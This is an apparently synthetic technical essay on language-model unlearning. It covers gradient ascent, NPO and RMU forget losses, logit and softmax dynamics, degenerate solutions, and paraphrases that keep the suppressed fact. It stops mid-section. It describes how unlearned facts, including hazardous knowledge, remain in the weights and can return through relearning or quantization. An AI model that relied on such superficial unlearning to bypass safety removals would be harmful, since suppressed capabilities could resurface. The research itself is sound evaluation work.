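# Cheap ways to lower forget-set probability in language model unlearning

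## How a forget loss works, and what it leaves undetermined

Machine unlearning aims to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen some of its training data. Language models memorize passages from that data, and some of those passages contain private details, copyrighted prose or knowledge useful for making weapons. Retraining from scratch without the unwanted text would certainly remove its influence, but this is too expensive for large models. Researchers instead train the finished model a little further, with an objective designed to remove the unwanted text. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 180 papers and treats this extra training as the main approach in the field.

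The extra training usually uses a forget set of texts that the model should stop reproducing and a retain set of texts on which its behaviour should stay the same. *TOFU* (Maini and colleagues, 2024) provides a benchmark with a clean split between the two. GPT-4 invented 200 authors and wrote 20 question-answer pairs about each. The researchers trained a model on all 4,000 pairs, and the task is to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors while it keeps the others. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) says that the result should ideally behave like a model trained on the retain set alone.

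### From a prompt to a probability

For example, the forget set might contain the prompt "The capital of France is" followed by "Paris". A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position in the prompt it keeps a running vector called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Some of those layers copy information from other positions, so after the last layer, the vector at "is", written $h$, can carry information about France and about capitals.

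The model now normalizes $h$. It divides the vector by its own overall scale and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight, as Xu (2026) sets out in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* for the Pythia, Llama and Qwen models. Doubling the length of $h$ therefore has no effect on anything that follows. Then comes the unembedding, a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. The dot product of a row with the normalized vector is that token's logit, a raw score $z$ that can be any number. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

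$$p(\text{Paris}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{Paris}}}}{\sum_{v} e^{z_v}}, \qquad \log p(\text{Paris}) = z_{\text{Paris}} - \log \sum_{v} e^{z_v}.$$

The sums run over the whole vocabulary. "Paris" is the target token here, and every other token is a competing token. The logarithmic form shows that "Paris" can become unlikely because its own logit falls or because the sum over competing tokens grows. Only differences between logits matter, since adding the same amount to every logit changes no probability. In Xu's example, "She poured the milk into the", both "cup" and "glass" are likely next words. Raising their logits by the same amount doesn't change which is more likely, but a much smaller change in the difference between them can reverse the order.

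### Four forget losses

$\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to the continuation $y$ after the prompt $x$, and $\theta_0$ is the parameters before unlearning. $D_f$ is the forget set and $D_r$ is the retain set. Each formula below is a loss that training minimizes.

Gradient ascent (GA) takes the ordinary training loss, cross-entropy, and reverses its sign on the forget set:

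$$L_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

Gradient ascent (GA) minimizes the log-probability of the forget text, so any fall in that probability lowers the loss, and the loss can keep falling without limit. Zhang and colleagues found that, in a simple linear classifier, an example the model has already forgotten still contributes a gradient of roughly constant size, so the parameters keep drifting at a steady rate. When they trained Llama-2-7B with GA to forget 5% of the authors in TOFU, the model quickly lost all its general abilities and its answers turned to gibberish.

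The usual repair is to add a retain term:

$$L_{\text{GA+retain}} = L_{\text{GA}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

This objective favors low probability on the forget text and high probability on the retain text, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. Maini and colleagues call the version with $\lambda = 1$ gradient difference. To save computation, they drew one retain example at random for each forget example, so the retain term is computed on only a sample of the text it is meant to protect.

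Negative preference optimization (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues introduced, treats the forget text as a rejected answer and compares its probability with the original model's:

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

The NPO gradient is the GA gradient multiplied by a weight, $2\pi_\theta^\beta / (\pi_\theta^\beta + \pi_{\theta_0}^\beta)$. The weight is 1 at the start of training. With $\beta = 1$, it drops to about 0.02 once the text is a hundred times less likely than it was, so NPO does little to lower the probability further. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a logistic model, the parameters' distance from their starting point grows logarithmically with the number of steps under NPO and linearly under GA. In their TOFU experiments at 10%, NPO with a retain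 term was the only method that reached a meaningful level of forgetting and kept most of the model's other abilities. NPO is more stable than GA, but its loss still doesn't specify what the model should output in place of the forget text.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) leaves output probabilities out altogether. Li and colleagues introduced it alongside a test of hazardous knowledge in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). With $M_\theta(x)$ for the hidden state at one chosen middle layer, the loss is

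$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big\|M_\theta(x) - c\,u\big\|^2 + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big\|M_\theta(x) - M_{\theta_0}(x)\big\|^2.$$

Here $u$ is a random unit vector, drawn once and then fixed, and $c$ sets the length of the target. The loss pushes the model's states on forget text toward $c\,u$ and keeps its states on retain text close to their original values. "Paris" becomes unlikely as a by-product, because the later layers receive a vector that contains no useful information about France. An earlier version of the method, Contrastive Unlearn Tuning, steered along a more meaningful direction, the difference between the model's states on the prompts "You are a novice at" and "You are an expert at" some hazardous subject. RMU uses a random direction instead.

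### One number per token, billions of weights

These formulas constrain only a small part of how the weights change. Forgetting 20 TOFU authors involves 400 answers. Even if each has 100 tokens, a generous estimate, that makes 40,000 token probabilities, while a model like Llama-2-7B has seven billion weights, or about 175,000 per probability. If $g$ is the gradient of $\log p(\text{Paris})$ with respect to the parameters, a small change $\Delta\theta$ moves that log-probability by about $g \cdot \Delta\theta$. All small changes with the same component along $g$ therefore lower it by approximately the same amount, whatever they do in the other dimensions.

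GA constrains less than one number per token, since it averages over whole sequences. The probability of a sentence is the product of its token probabilities, so one very unlikely token can make the whole sentence unlikely. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026) proved a bound showing that if half the tokens of a 20-token sentence have probability 0.1 or less, the model reproduces the whole sentence with probability at most one in ten billion, whatever happens at the other ten positions. The ten suppressed tokens could be names and dates, but they could just as well be "the" and "of". Di Gennaro and colleagues conclude that the usual forget losses specify only what should become less likely, and that a model can satisfy them by concentrating probability on a few alternatives, spreading it thinly over many, or making worse predictions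 in general.

RMU constrains more, since it sets a target for a whole activation vector at every forget token. But it does so at only one layer, and the original method updates only that layer and the two below it, so anything the other layers store about the forget set remains there.

A retain term narrows the choice of updates by penalizing those that change the model's behavior on the retain examples, which rules out the crudest kinds of damage. Many of the remaining updates have the same effect on the forget and retain sets but different effects on other inputs.

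### How "Paris" can become unlikely

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, use "The capital of France is Paris" to show that a model can lower a sentence's probability in several ways. It can lose the link between France and Paris, which is the intended result. It can forget what "capital" means, which also affects "The capital of Spain is Madrid" (they measured this spillover at 84% of the effect on the French fact). Or it can stop treating "is" as a word that calls for an answer.

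Other changes leave this knowledge intact and change the scores. The table shows an invented example where "Paris" starts with a logit of 14, "Lyon" with 9, and 30,000 other tokens with 0 each. Each change lowers the probability of "Paris" to 1%.

| Change | Logit of "Paris" | Logit of "Lyon" | Probability of "Paris" | Probability of "Lyon" | Most likely token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 9 | 97% | 0.7% | Paris |
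| Lower "Paris" only | 6.0 | 9 | 1% | 21% | Lyon |
| Raise "Lyon" only | 14 | 18.6 | 1% | 99% | Lyon |
| Shrink every logit to 41% of its size | 5.7 | 3.7 | 1% | 0.1% | Paris |

GA and NPO give the last three rows exactly the same loss, but the three models would behave differently for a user. When only the score for "Lyon" has risen, the model states a falsehood with near certainty. When all the scores have shrunk, "Paris" is still the most likely token, so a system that always picks the top token still answers correctly. Shrinking the scores lowers the probability of "Paris" so much because the vocabulary is large: 30,000 tokens that each had negligible probability now together hold almost 99% of it.

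It is also unclear whether 1% is the right figure. A model that had never read about the French capital would presumably guess among French cities, and might give "Paris" well over 1%. For this reason, Maini and colleagues score forgetting by comparing the unlearned model with one trained without the forget set. GA tends to overshoot the point where the two models match most closely. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, its forgetting score rose briefly and then collapsed.

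Training can also lower the probability by moving the hidden state $h$ at the word "is", so that the unembedding produces scores that fit something other than the end of this sentence. The displacement need not be large. In ten open models, Xu took the component of the final hidden state along the 5% of directions that the unembedding amplifies least, and replaced it with its average over other texts. This moved the logits less than random changes of the same length did, but it changed the predicted distribution several times as much on average. The effect was larger than that of the random changes in only 47 to 68% of documents, depending on the model. Xu was not studying unlearning and used no forget loss, but the result is a reason not to judge a change by how far it moves a vector.

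### Degenerate and cheap solutions

A degenerate solution is a change to the model that scores well on the forget loss without removing the stored fact. Every row of the table could be one. So could the loss of the word "capital", since the model may still link France to Paris. Output probabilities alone cannot show whether a fact is gone, so researchers use relearning tests, in which they train the unlearned model briefly on related facts and check whether the suppressed ones return. Sondej and Yang point to earlier experiments by Deeb and Roger in which supposedly unlearned facts came back after training on an entirely separate set of facts. The new training could hardly have supplied the unlearned facts, so the model must still have stored them.

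Cheapness is a separate property. A change is cheap if it buys a large fall in forget-text probability for a small movement of the parameters:

$$\text{cheapness} = \frac{\log \pi_{\theta_0}(y \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\|\theta - \theta_0\|}.$$

For very small steps, plain gradient descent on the GA loss moves in exactly the direction that makes this ratio largest. AdamW, the optimizer in the TOFU experiments, rescales each weight's step, so its direction matches less closely. The ratio has no term for facts, so the solutions with the highest ratio may also be degenerate.

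The ratio does not measure damage to the retain set. Multiplying the few thousand weights of the final normalization by 0.41 would produce the last row of the table while changing only a tiny fraction of the model, but it would also flatten the model's predictions on all other text. A change that lowers the probability of "Paris" only after questions about France would spare the retain set, but it might require a larger change to the weights, because the network has to treat those questions differently from all others.

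Researchers measure damage to what a model should retain in several ways. Maini and colleagues take the harmonic mean of nine scores, measured on the retained authors, real authors and general facts, so that one very low score sharply lowers the combined score. Sondej and Yang track the loss on ordinary Wikipedia text. When they stopped two popular methods, gradient difference and Circuit Breakers, as soon as that loss had risen by 0.1%, the best result was a drop of one percentage point in accuracy on hazardous questions. At least in that set-up, on Llama-3.1-8B, the methods achieved almost no forgetting without damage elsewhere.

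The degenerate solutions that researchers have described fall into three families. In the first, competing tokens gain the probability that the target loses, as "Lyon" does in the table. In the second, the logits or the activations inside the network change size. In the third, training pushes the hidden states of forget text along one direction, whatever the text is about. These can occur together, most clearly in RMU, whose target $c\,u$ has both a direction and a length. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) describes the outcome as a collapse of all forget-set states to a single point. Sondej and Yang noticed a similar mixture in losses that only require the new hidden state to point away from the old one. Adding a large random vector satisfies such a loss, but the original state stays in the sum and the activations grow.

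## Raising competing tokens instead of lowering the target

Softmax makes the probabilities at each position add up to 1, so any probability the target token loses goes to other tokens. Each step of gradient ascent (GA) lowers the target token's logit and raises the logits of its competitors, with the most likely competitors rising the most.

### The gradient on each logit

Suppose first that training could change every logit at a position independently. These are free logits, a simplification that a real network doesn't satisfy. For a target token $t$, the GA loss at one position is $\log p_t = z_t - \log \sum_v e^{z_v}$. The derivative of the second term with respect to any logit $z_k$ is $e^{z_k}/\sum_v e^{z_v}$, which is just $p_k$. This gives

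$$\frac{\partial \log p_t}{\partial z_t} = 1 - p_t, \qquad \frac{\partial \log p_t}{\partial z_j} = -p_j \quad (j \neq t).$$

A gradient descent step of size $\eta$ subtracts $\eta(1-p_t)$ from the target's logit and adds $\eta p_j$ to each competitor's. The competitors' probabilities add up to $1-p_t$, so the total increase in their logits equals the decrease in the target's. Each competitor's increase is proportional to its probability, so a competitor at 15% gets three times the increase of one at 5%.

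*SIEVE* (2026), a method for models that handle images and text, derives the same gradient signs and applies them at every position its forget loss covers, including the prompt. Negative preference optimization (NPO) multiplies these gradients by one weight for the whole answer, so it pushes the logits in the same direction but less strongly.

For example, suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with probabilities 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and the first is the target. A step of size 2 lowers the target's logit by 2 × 0.20 = 0.40 and raises the competitors' logits by 0.30 and 0.10. The table compares the full step with lowering only the target's logit and with raising only the competitors' logits.

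| Change to the logits | Target | Stronger competitor | Weaker competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.800 | 0.150 | 0.050 |
| Full step | 0.675 | 0.255 | 0.070 |
| Lower the target only | 0.728 | 0.204 | 0.068 |
| Raise the competitors only | 0.756 | 0.191 | 0.052 |

Lowering the target alone takes it to about 0.73, and raising the competitors alone takes it to about 0.76. For small steps, the fall in log-probability splits neatly into the two parts:

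$$\Delta \log p_t \approx -\eta\Big[(1-p_t)^2 + \sum_{j \neq t} p_j^2\Big].$$

The first term, 0.040 here, comes from lowering the target's own logit. The second, 0.025, comes from raising the competitors' logits, so the competitors account for 38% of the fall. The second term can never exceed the first, and the two are equal only when a single competitor holds all the remaining probability. If 1,000 competitors shared the remaining 20% equally, they would account for only 0.1% of the fall. So on free logits, GA lowers the target's logit and raises the competitors' logits at the same time, but raising the competitors never accounts for most of the fall. Their share is larger when the remaining probability is more concentrated.

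The push grows as training lowers the target's probability. *CE-U* (2025) points out that $1-p_t$ is tiny when the model is confident of the target and large when the target is unlikely. Per unit of step size, the push on the logit of "Paris" is 0.03 when its probability is 97% and 0.99 when its probability is 1%. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) adds that this push doesn't fade as the probability approaches zero, which is why plain GA never converges. The total push on competitors is also $1-p_t$, so they get most of their boost after the target has lost most of its probability.

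### Do competitors keep their ratios?

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters*, argue that the GA loss leaves the ratios between competitors unchanged, a property they call logit-ratio preservation. On their account, as $p_t$ goes to zero, a competitor that started with probability $p_s$ ends with

$$p_s' = \frac{p_s}{1-p_t}.$$

In the three-token example, the competitors would end with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. The paper uses this result to explain why a model that forgets a word may use its synonym instead, since the second most likely token gains the largest share of the forgotten word's probability.

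Their derivation assumes, as they note, that the update to the normalization term is uniform, which in effect requires every competitor's logit to change by the same amount. This is exactly true if only the target's logit changes, but a gradient step on free logits adds $\eta p_j$ to the logit of each competitor $j$, so likelier competitors gain more. One step multiplies the ratio of competitor $i$'s probability to competitor $j$'s by $e^{\eta(p_i - p_j)}$, which is above 1 whenever $i$ is likelier. In the example, the ratio rises from 3 to about 3.7.

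The gap then feeds on itself, because the stronger competitor's larger probability earns it a larger push at the next step. Repeating the same step of size 2 gives:

| Steps | Target | Stronger competitor | Weaker competitor | Ratio of competitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 0.675 | 0.255 | 0.070 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 0.411 | 0.495 | 0.093 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 0.081 | 0.848 | 0.071 | 12 |
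| 4 | 0.003 | 0.980 | 0.017 | 56 |

The weaker competitor's logit rises at every step, but its probability starts to fall after the second step because the stronger competitor's logit rises much faster. The stronger competitor ends at 98%, not the 75% that fixed ratios would give. Zhai and colleagues are therefore right that a likely alternative takes over, but on free logits it does so more completely than their formula predicts. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) reports a similar effect for whole answers, with both GA and NPO at first raising the probability of close paraphrases.

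How strong this effect is depends on whether any competitor stands out at the start. In the earlier invented example, "Paris" has a logit of 14, "Lyon" has 9, and 30,000 other tokens have 0. On free logits with very small steps, each unit that "Lyon" gains costs "Paris" $1 + 30{,}000\,e^{-z_{\text{Lyon}}}$ units. Adding these up gives

$$14 - z_{\text{Paris}} = (z_{\text{Lyon}} - 9) + 30{,}000\,\big(e^{-9} - e^{-z_{\text{Lyon}}}\big).$$

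By the time "Paris" reaches 1%, its logit has fallen by about 6.5 and the logit of "Lyon" has risen by about 3, while the other logits have barely changed. "Lyon" has about 83% of the probability, compared with 21% if only the logit of "Paris" had fallen. If the logit of "Lyon" had started at 5 instead of 9, "Paris" would still have started with a probability of about 98%. But "Lyon" would have finished with only about 0.5%, and the 30,000 other tokens would have shared nearly all the rest.

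Other losses keep the ratios between the other tokens' probabilities fixed by design. *DETER* (2026), which suppresses knowledge during pretraining, has an option that copies the model's current logits and changes only the target's, so that the target's probability becomes one divided by the vocabulary size. It then trains the model toward that distribution. *CE-U* sets the target's logit to minus infinity in a similar copy, so in the three-token example the model would train toward 0, 0.75 and 0.25, the same end point that Zhai and colleagues derive for GA. CE-U's gradient is also largest when the model is most confident. *SHRED* (2026) has a variant called retrieval unlearning, which demotes only the memorized token, and another called knowledge unlearning, which also demotes the model's most probable alternatives.

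Di Gennaro and colleagues use a loss that lowers the target and deliberately raises a selected set of other tokens, giving more lift to those that already have more weight in the set. The loss switches off once the target's margin over these tokens is low enough. This limits how far the process in the second table can run, but the loss still favors the strongest selected competitor.

Zhai and colleagues' remedy pulls the $K$ largest logits toward one common value, so that no alternative keeps a lead. When they tested $K = 1$, which acts only on the most likely token, model utility fell to nearly 0.0001. It recovered as $K$ grew and levelled off at around 5,000. They attribute the collapse to probability shifting to synonyms, but this is doubtful, because a synonym that gains probability on forget text doesn't obviously damage answers about other authors, which is what utility measures. For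 this test, they also applied the loss to the full sequence rather than to the first few sensitive tokens, so it may have lowered the probability of ordinary words such as "the" and "of". Since utility is a harmonic mean, one collapsed score could also account for the fall.

### Why real logits don't move freely

Di Gennaro and colleagues add a caveat to their derivation. A token's logit can change even if it receives no direct gradient, because updates to the network's shared weights also affect other logits, and the retain term adds its own gradient.

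A slightly more realistic case shows what sharing can do. Suppose training can move only the normalized final vector, while the unembedding stays fixed. If $w_v$ is the unembedding row for token $v$, the gradient of $\log p_t$ with respect to that vector is $w_t - \sum_v p_v w_v$, and a step against it changes the logit of token $i$ by

$$\Delta z_i = -\eta\, w_i \cdot \Big(w_t - \sum_v p_v w_v\Big).$$

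In a trained model, how a token moves depends on its unembedding row as well as its probability. If the rows for "Lyon" and "Paris" are similar because both are French cities, "Lyon" may fall along with "Paris", and an unrelated token whose row points the other way may rise instead. The free-logit calculation gives the direct force on each competitor, but it can't reliably predict which one will become most likely.

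### Training on the target's logit alone

If the rise of competing tokens is a problem, an obvious fix is a loss that ignores them. Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested such a loss in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*. They suspected that unlearning sometimes masks a capability by amplifying other behaviour, which they call "drowning out", and looked for ways to favour erasing the capability instead. These included restrictions that let weights or activations only shrink, and the selective logit loss, which skips softmax and trains on the logits directly.

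Training on $z_t$ alone would have an obvious loophole. The model could lower every logit by the same amount, which lowers the loss without changing a single probability. Sondej and colleagues therefore subtract the average of all the logits, so that any shift common to all of them cancels out. Their text describes an average, but the formula they print has a sum:

$$\text{logit loss} = z_t - \sum_i z_i.$$

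The difference matters because the sum includes $z_t$, so the target's logit cancels and the loss becomes $-\sum_{i \neq t} z_i$. Taken literally, this loss would put no pressure on the target and would only raise competitors, the opposite of the intended effect. Raising all the logits together would also lower it, so the loophole would remain, with logits rising instead of falling. The printed sum is probably a slip.

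With the average over a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the derivative is $1 - 1/V$ for the target and $-1/V$ for each competitor. The total upward push on competitors still equals the downward push on the target, but every competitor now gets the same tiny share, whatever its probability. If the logits are free parameters, the ratios between competitors' probabilities therefore stay fixed. Zhai and colleagues assumed this uniform update for GA.

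Sondej and colleagues found that the selective loss performed quite well and sometimes beat both the cross-entropy and entropy losses, but wasn't very reliable across datasets. On questions and answers about animal cruelty, ordinary cross-entropy had the largest effect. They chose negative cross-entropy for their main comparisons of forget loss because it did best there, and chose negative entropy for the multiple-choice test of hazardous biology.

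Most of this evidence comes from small experiments that screened dozens of components, most of them in isolation, on Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter model, with Python code as the forget set. Each method was scored by its forget-set loss after a fixed amount of relearning. But this loss is still a cross-entropy, which can be high because the target's logit is low or because a competitor's is high. If raised competitors were the main reason that unlearned knowledge comes back, a loss that doesn't favour strong competitors should have won fairly consistently, and it didn't.

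Sondej and Yang later tried a simpler version that minimizes the target's logit but stops at 0. It outperformed negative cross-entropy and negative entropy, and it strongly prevented the model from recalling the harmful answer. But the model could still recognize that answer in multiple-choice questions. This makes sense if the fact is still stored, because a multiple-choice prompt already contains the answer and the model only has to select it. A low score for the answer's words at the end of a sentence may not matter there. Losses aimed at hidden states removed both recall and recognition.

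Sondej and Yang consider recognition much less harmful than recall, but they take the result as a warning that the approach may fail to generalize in other ways.

### What replaces the target in trained models

In *ReLearn*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared the five most likely next tokens before and after unlearning to see which ones replaced the suppressed tokens. They used the KnowUnDo benchmark to unlearn private details about invented people from Llama-2-7B-chat and Gemma-2-2B. Their versions of GA and NPO both had a retain term and updated only the parts of the model with the largest forget gradients.

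Llama-2 initially gave several tokens substantial probability. After NPO, the second most likely token became the most likely, and Xu and colleagues note that this token can itself be sensitive. After GA, the probability moved to seemingly random tokens. Gemma initially gave one token nearly all the probability, and unlearning spread it more evenly over random tokens. Xu and colleagues use the term "probability seesaw" for the general pattern, in which lowering the target token's probability raises the probability of other tokens.

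Most of this fits the free-logit calculation. A clear runner-up, as in Llama-2, becomes the top token, and without one the probability spreads across many tokens. The GA result on Llama-2 is harder to explain. Xu and colleagues describe a second stage in which GA also suppresses the new top token. But the GA loss at a given position pushes down only the target there and directly raises the runner-up, so something else must cause the second stage. Perhaps the runner-up is the target at other positions in the forget set, or perhaps GA had by then damaged weights that many predictions share.

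The generated answers suggest that shared weights matter a great deal. Asked how fans could reach an invented person called Priya Gupta, the original Llama-2 model gave an email address and a street address. After either GA or NPO, the model only repeated the word "at". These outputs had perplexities of 1.22 and 1.25, or a typical probability of about 80% per token. So the models put most of their probability on one word that doesn't answer the question, rather than spreading it evenly over many words.

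The same word, "at", also appeared in answers the models were supposed to keep. Asked a retain-set question about which other awards Marco Rossi had been nominated for, the GA model wrote "at at" several times in the middle of a sentence about literary prizes. The score for "at" seems to have risen in general, not just on the forget questions. Such a change would be cheap in the sense defined earlier, but it greatly harms the retained answers. GPT-4o rated their fluency at 1.44 out of 5 for GA and 2.98 for NPO, compared with 4.99 for the original model.

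The private details also seem to have remained in the weights. When Xu and colleagues converted the unlearned models from one 16-bit number format to a less precise one, their measure of forgetting fell by 9.7% for GA and 18.2% for NPO. Rounding adds no information about the invented people, so any details that came back must already have been in the weights.

*Visual-Guided Key-Token Regularization for Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) plots next-token probabilities for models that take images as well as text, after applying several unlearning methods on the MLLMU benchmark. When the task was to forget 15% of the data, models trained with either GA or NPO could no longer respond normally and predicted rare or irrelevant tokens. At 10%, the NPO model still did reasonably well on the data it was supposed to retain, but the GA model had already started to lose that data.

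## Paraphrases that inherit the lost probability

A model can state the same fact in many different sentences. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* used negative preference optimization (NPO) to make Llama-3.2-1B forget 10% of the TOFU authors. When asked which language the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in, the unlearned model replied, "She mainly writes in English." The training answer was "Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience."

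The forget loss covers only the tokens of the training answer, each predicted from the words before it. At the first position it lowers the probability of "Hsiao", which lets "She" gain probability. The loss has no term for the word after "She mainly writes in", so the probability of "English" there changes only if the update to the shared weights happens to affect it. A model can therefore give the training sentence a tiny probability and still state the fact in a sentence that opens differently.

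### The squeezing effect in preference training

The squeezing effect got its name in research on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred ($y_w$) and one rejected ($y_l$):

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_0}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_0}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

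Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Removing the preferred answer from this formula gives NPO, up to a constant factor.

Researchers had noticed that if DPO runs for too long, even the preferred answers become less likely. Ren and Sutherland (2025) proposed the squeezing effect as the explanation in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) defines it as an effect in which training moves probability from all other answers to the model's most confident one. Other researchers use the name for the drop in the preferred answer's probability. In unlearning, the term refers to probability moving from a suppressed answer to other answers that were already likely, often paraphrases.

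The effect is strongest when training pushes down an answer that is already unlikely. For example, suppose each whole answer has its own score and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Gradient ascent (GA) has already reduced the forget answer, "The capital of France is Paris", to 1%, and now takes one more step of size 1:

| Answer | Before the step | After the step |
|---|---|---|
| "It's Paris." | 60% | 68.3% |
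| "Paris is the capital." | 30% | 25.3% |
| "I'm not sure." | 9% | 6.2% |
| "The capital of France is Paris." | 1% | 0.2% |

The forget answer loses 0.8 percentage points, but the most likely answer, "It's Paris.", gains 8.3. As with single tokens, GA pushes down an unlikely answer's score at almost full strength and gives the most likely competitor the largest boost, here 0.60 against 0.30 and 0.09. "It's Paris." therefore also takes probability from the other answers, including "Paris is the capital.", which states the same fact. If the step had lowered only the forget answer's score, "It's Paris." would have reached just 60.4%.

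This again depends on the model already giving one output much more probability than the others. *SPS* (2026) describes the same condition in reinforcement learning, where updates to an already uneven distribution further increase the probability of its most likely output.

In a real network, the answers also share weights. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, splits the effect of a training step on answer $y_u$ into three factors. For any other answer $y_o$ and a small step,

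$$\Delta \log \pi(y_o \mid x) \approx -\eta\, \mathcal{A}(y_o)\, \mathcal{K}(y_o, y_u)\, \mathcal{G}(y_u).$$

$\mathcal{G}$ is the loss's push on the logits of the training answer. $\mathcal{K}$ measures how strongly a weight change that moves those logits also moves the logits of the other answer. $\mathcal{A}$ accounts for softmax. The table leaves out $\mathcal{K}$, so in practice a paraphrase whose logits depend on many of the same weights as the forget answer's could also lose probability.

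DPO should prevent much of this because it multiplies its gradient by $1 - a$, where $a$ is the value of $\sigma$ in the loss, so the push weakens as the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. But the factor starts at one half for every pair, even when the rejected answer already has a probability of one in a million. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images and text, attributes squeezing to these "easy negatives", for which the factor often doesn't weaken the push enough. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) offers a geometric explanation, in which the gaps between predicted and intended outputs grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply.

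Unlearning usually starts from the opposite situation, with a model that has memorized the forget answer and gives it most of the probability. The first steps move a lot of that probability to other outputs, and the process in the table takes over only once the forget answer is unlikely. At that point GA's updates are still nearly full strength, whereas NPO's have almost stopped.

It is also unclear how much this push shapes a model's final answers. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separated the two parts of DPO's gradient and tested which one moved the model toward the answers it eventually gave. On held-out prompts similar to the training data, most of this movement came from the preferred part, and the rejected part had no clear effect. The rejected part did shape answers to unfamiliar prompts later in training. Unlearning has no preferred answer,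 so these results may not apply to it.

### What happens to likely answers during unlearning

To look for squeezing in unlearning, *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* groups answers by how likely the model found them and tracks the log-probabilities of these groups and of the forget answers during training. Under both GA and NPO, the log-probabilities of the likely answers rose at first while those of the forget answers fell. The rise persisted under NPO but later faded under GA as the whole model broke down. The paper shows this as curves and doesn't state how large the rise was.

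After the researchers used GA to unlearn 10% of TOFU from Llama-3.1-8B, the model answered questions about forgotten, retained and real authors by repeating the word "always". It did the same when asked which city contains the Acropolis. The probability of the correct answer and the ROUGE-L score (how much of the training answer's wording the reply repeats) were both 0.00, which on a forget question looks like perfect unlearning.

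NPO's weight helps explain why its pattern lasts. The weight depends on the probability of the entire answer, which falls quickly when many tokens each become a little less likely. If training lowers each token of a 20-token answer from 0.9 to 0.7, the whole answer becomes about 150 times less likely. With $\beta = 1$, the weight is then only 0.013, so NPO has nearly stopped lowering the answer's probability while each original token is still the most likely one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight would be 0.75. The researchers tried values of $\beta$ from 0.05 to 1.

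### How often the fact survives

The paper calls these rephrased answers a systematic outcome of NPO, but it doesn't report how often they occur or what share of the models or answers that pass on ROUGE or perplexity still state the fact. Its evidence is eight NPO answers that the researchers chose to illustrate the problem. Across the eight, the probability of the training answer ranges from 0.06 to 0.37, and ROUGE-L from 0.08 to 0.37. For the question about Hsiao Yun-Hwa, the probability fell from 0.98 to 0.06 and ROUGE-L from 1.00 to 0.20.

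Four of the eight answers repeat a specific detail from the training answer:

- Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in English.
- Another author's books exist in Arabic, French and Spanish.
- Xin Lee Williams wrote a book called "The Village That Vanished".
- Williams grew up in Beijing.

A fifth answer sets an author's novels in India instead of South Asia, the setting in the training answer. The other three mostly repeat information from the question. When asked how growing up in Taipei inspired Wei-Jun Chen's work on sustainability, the model's answer was that Taipei's greenery and culture had influenced his writing on sustainability. It left out urbanisation and its effect on the environment, which the training answer was about.

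The Beijing answer isn't really a paraphrase either, because it opens with "Growing up in Beijing, Xin", exactly as the training answer does. NPO seems to have suppressed those words too weakly to stop the model from generating them, so the squeezing effect isn't needed to explain the match.

Three of the answers appear twice in the paper, word for word, labeled once as output from Llama-3.1-8B and once as output from Llama-3.2-1B. Two models of such different sizes are unlikely to produce three identical answers, so one of the labels is probably wrong.

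The researchers also had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, grade answers for naturalness and for similarity to the training answer. The similarity grades could easily overstate leakage, because the prompt includes the question but no instruction to ignore information the question already gives away. The judge might well count the Taipei answer as a close match. The scale is also contradictory. The prompt first describes 5 as success, which for unlearning should mean a different answer, and then defines 5 as identical meaning. The researchers interpret higher similarity scores as better forgetting, but a judge that followed the definition would have given those scores to answers that leaked more.

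### Penalizing the model's own favourite answers

The researchers' remedy is to unlearn the model's likely alternatives along with the training answer. They call the first version BS-T, for bootstrapping at the token level. At each position, it replaces the single target token with a mixture:

$$\mathbf{t} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathbf{e}_y + \lambda\,\mathbf{q}.$$

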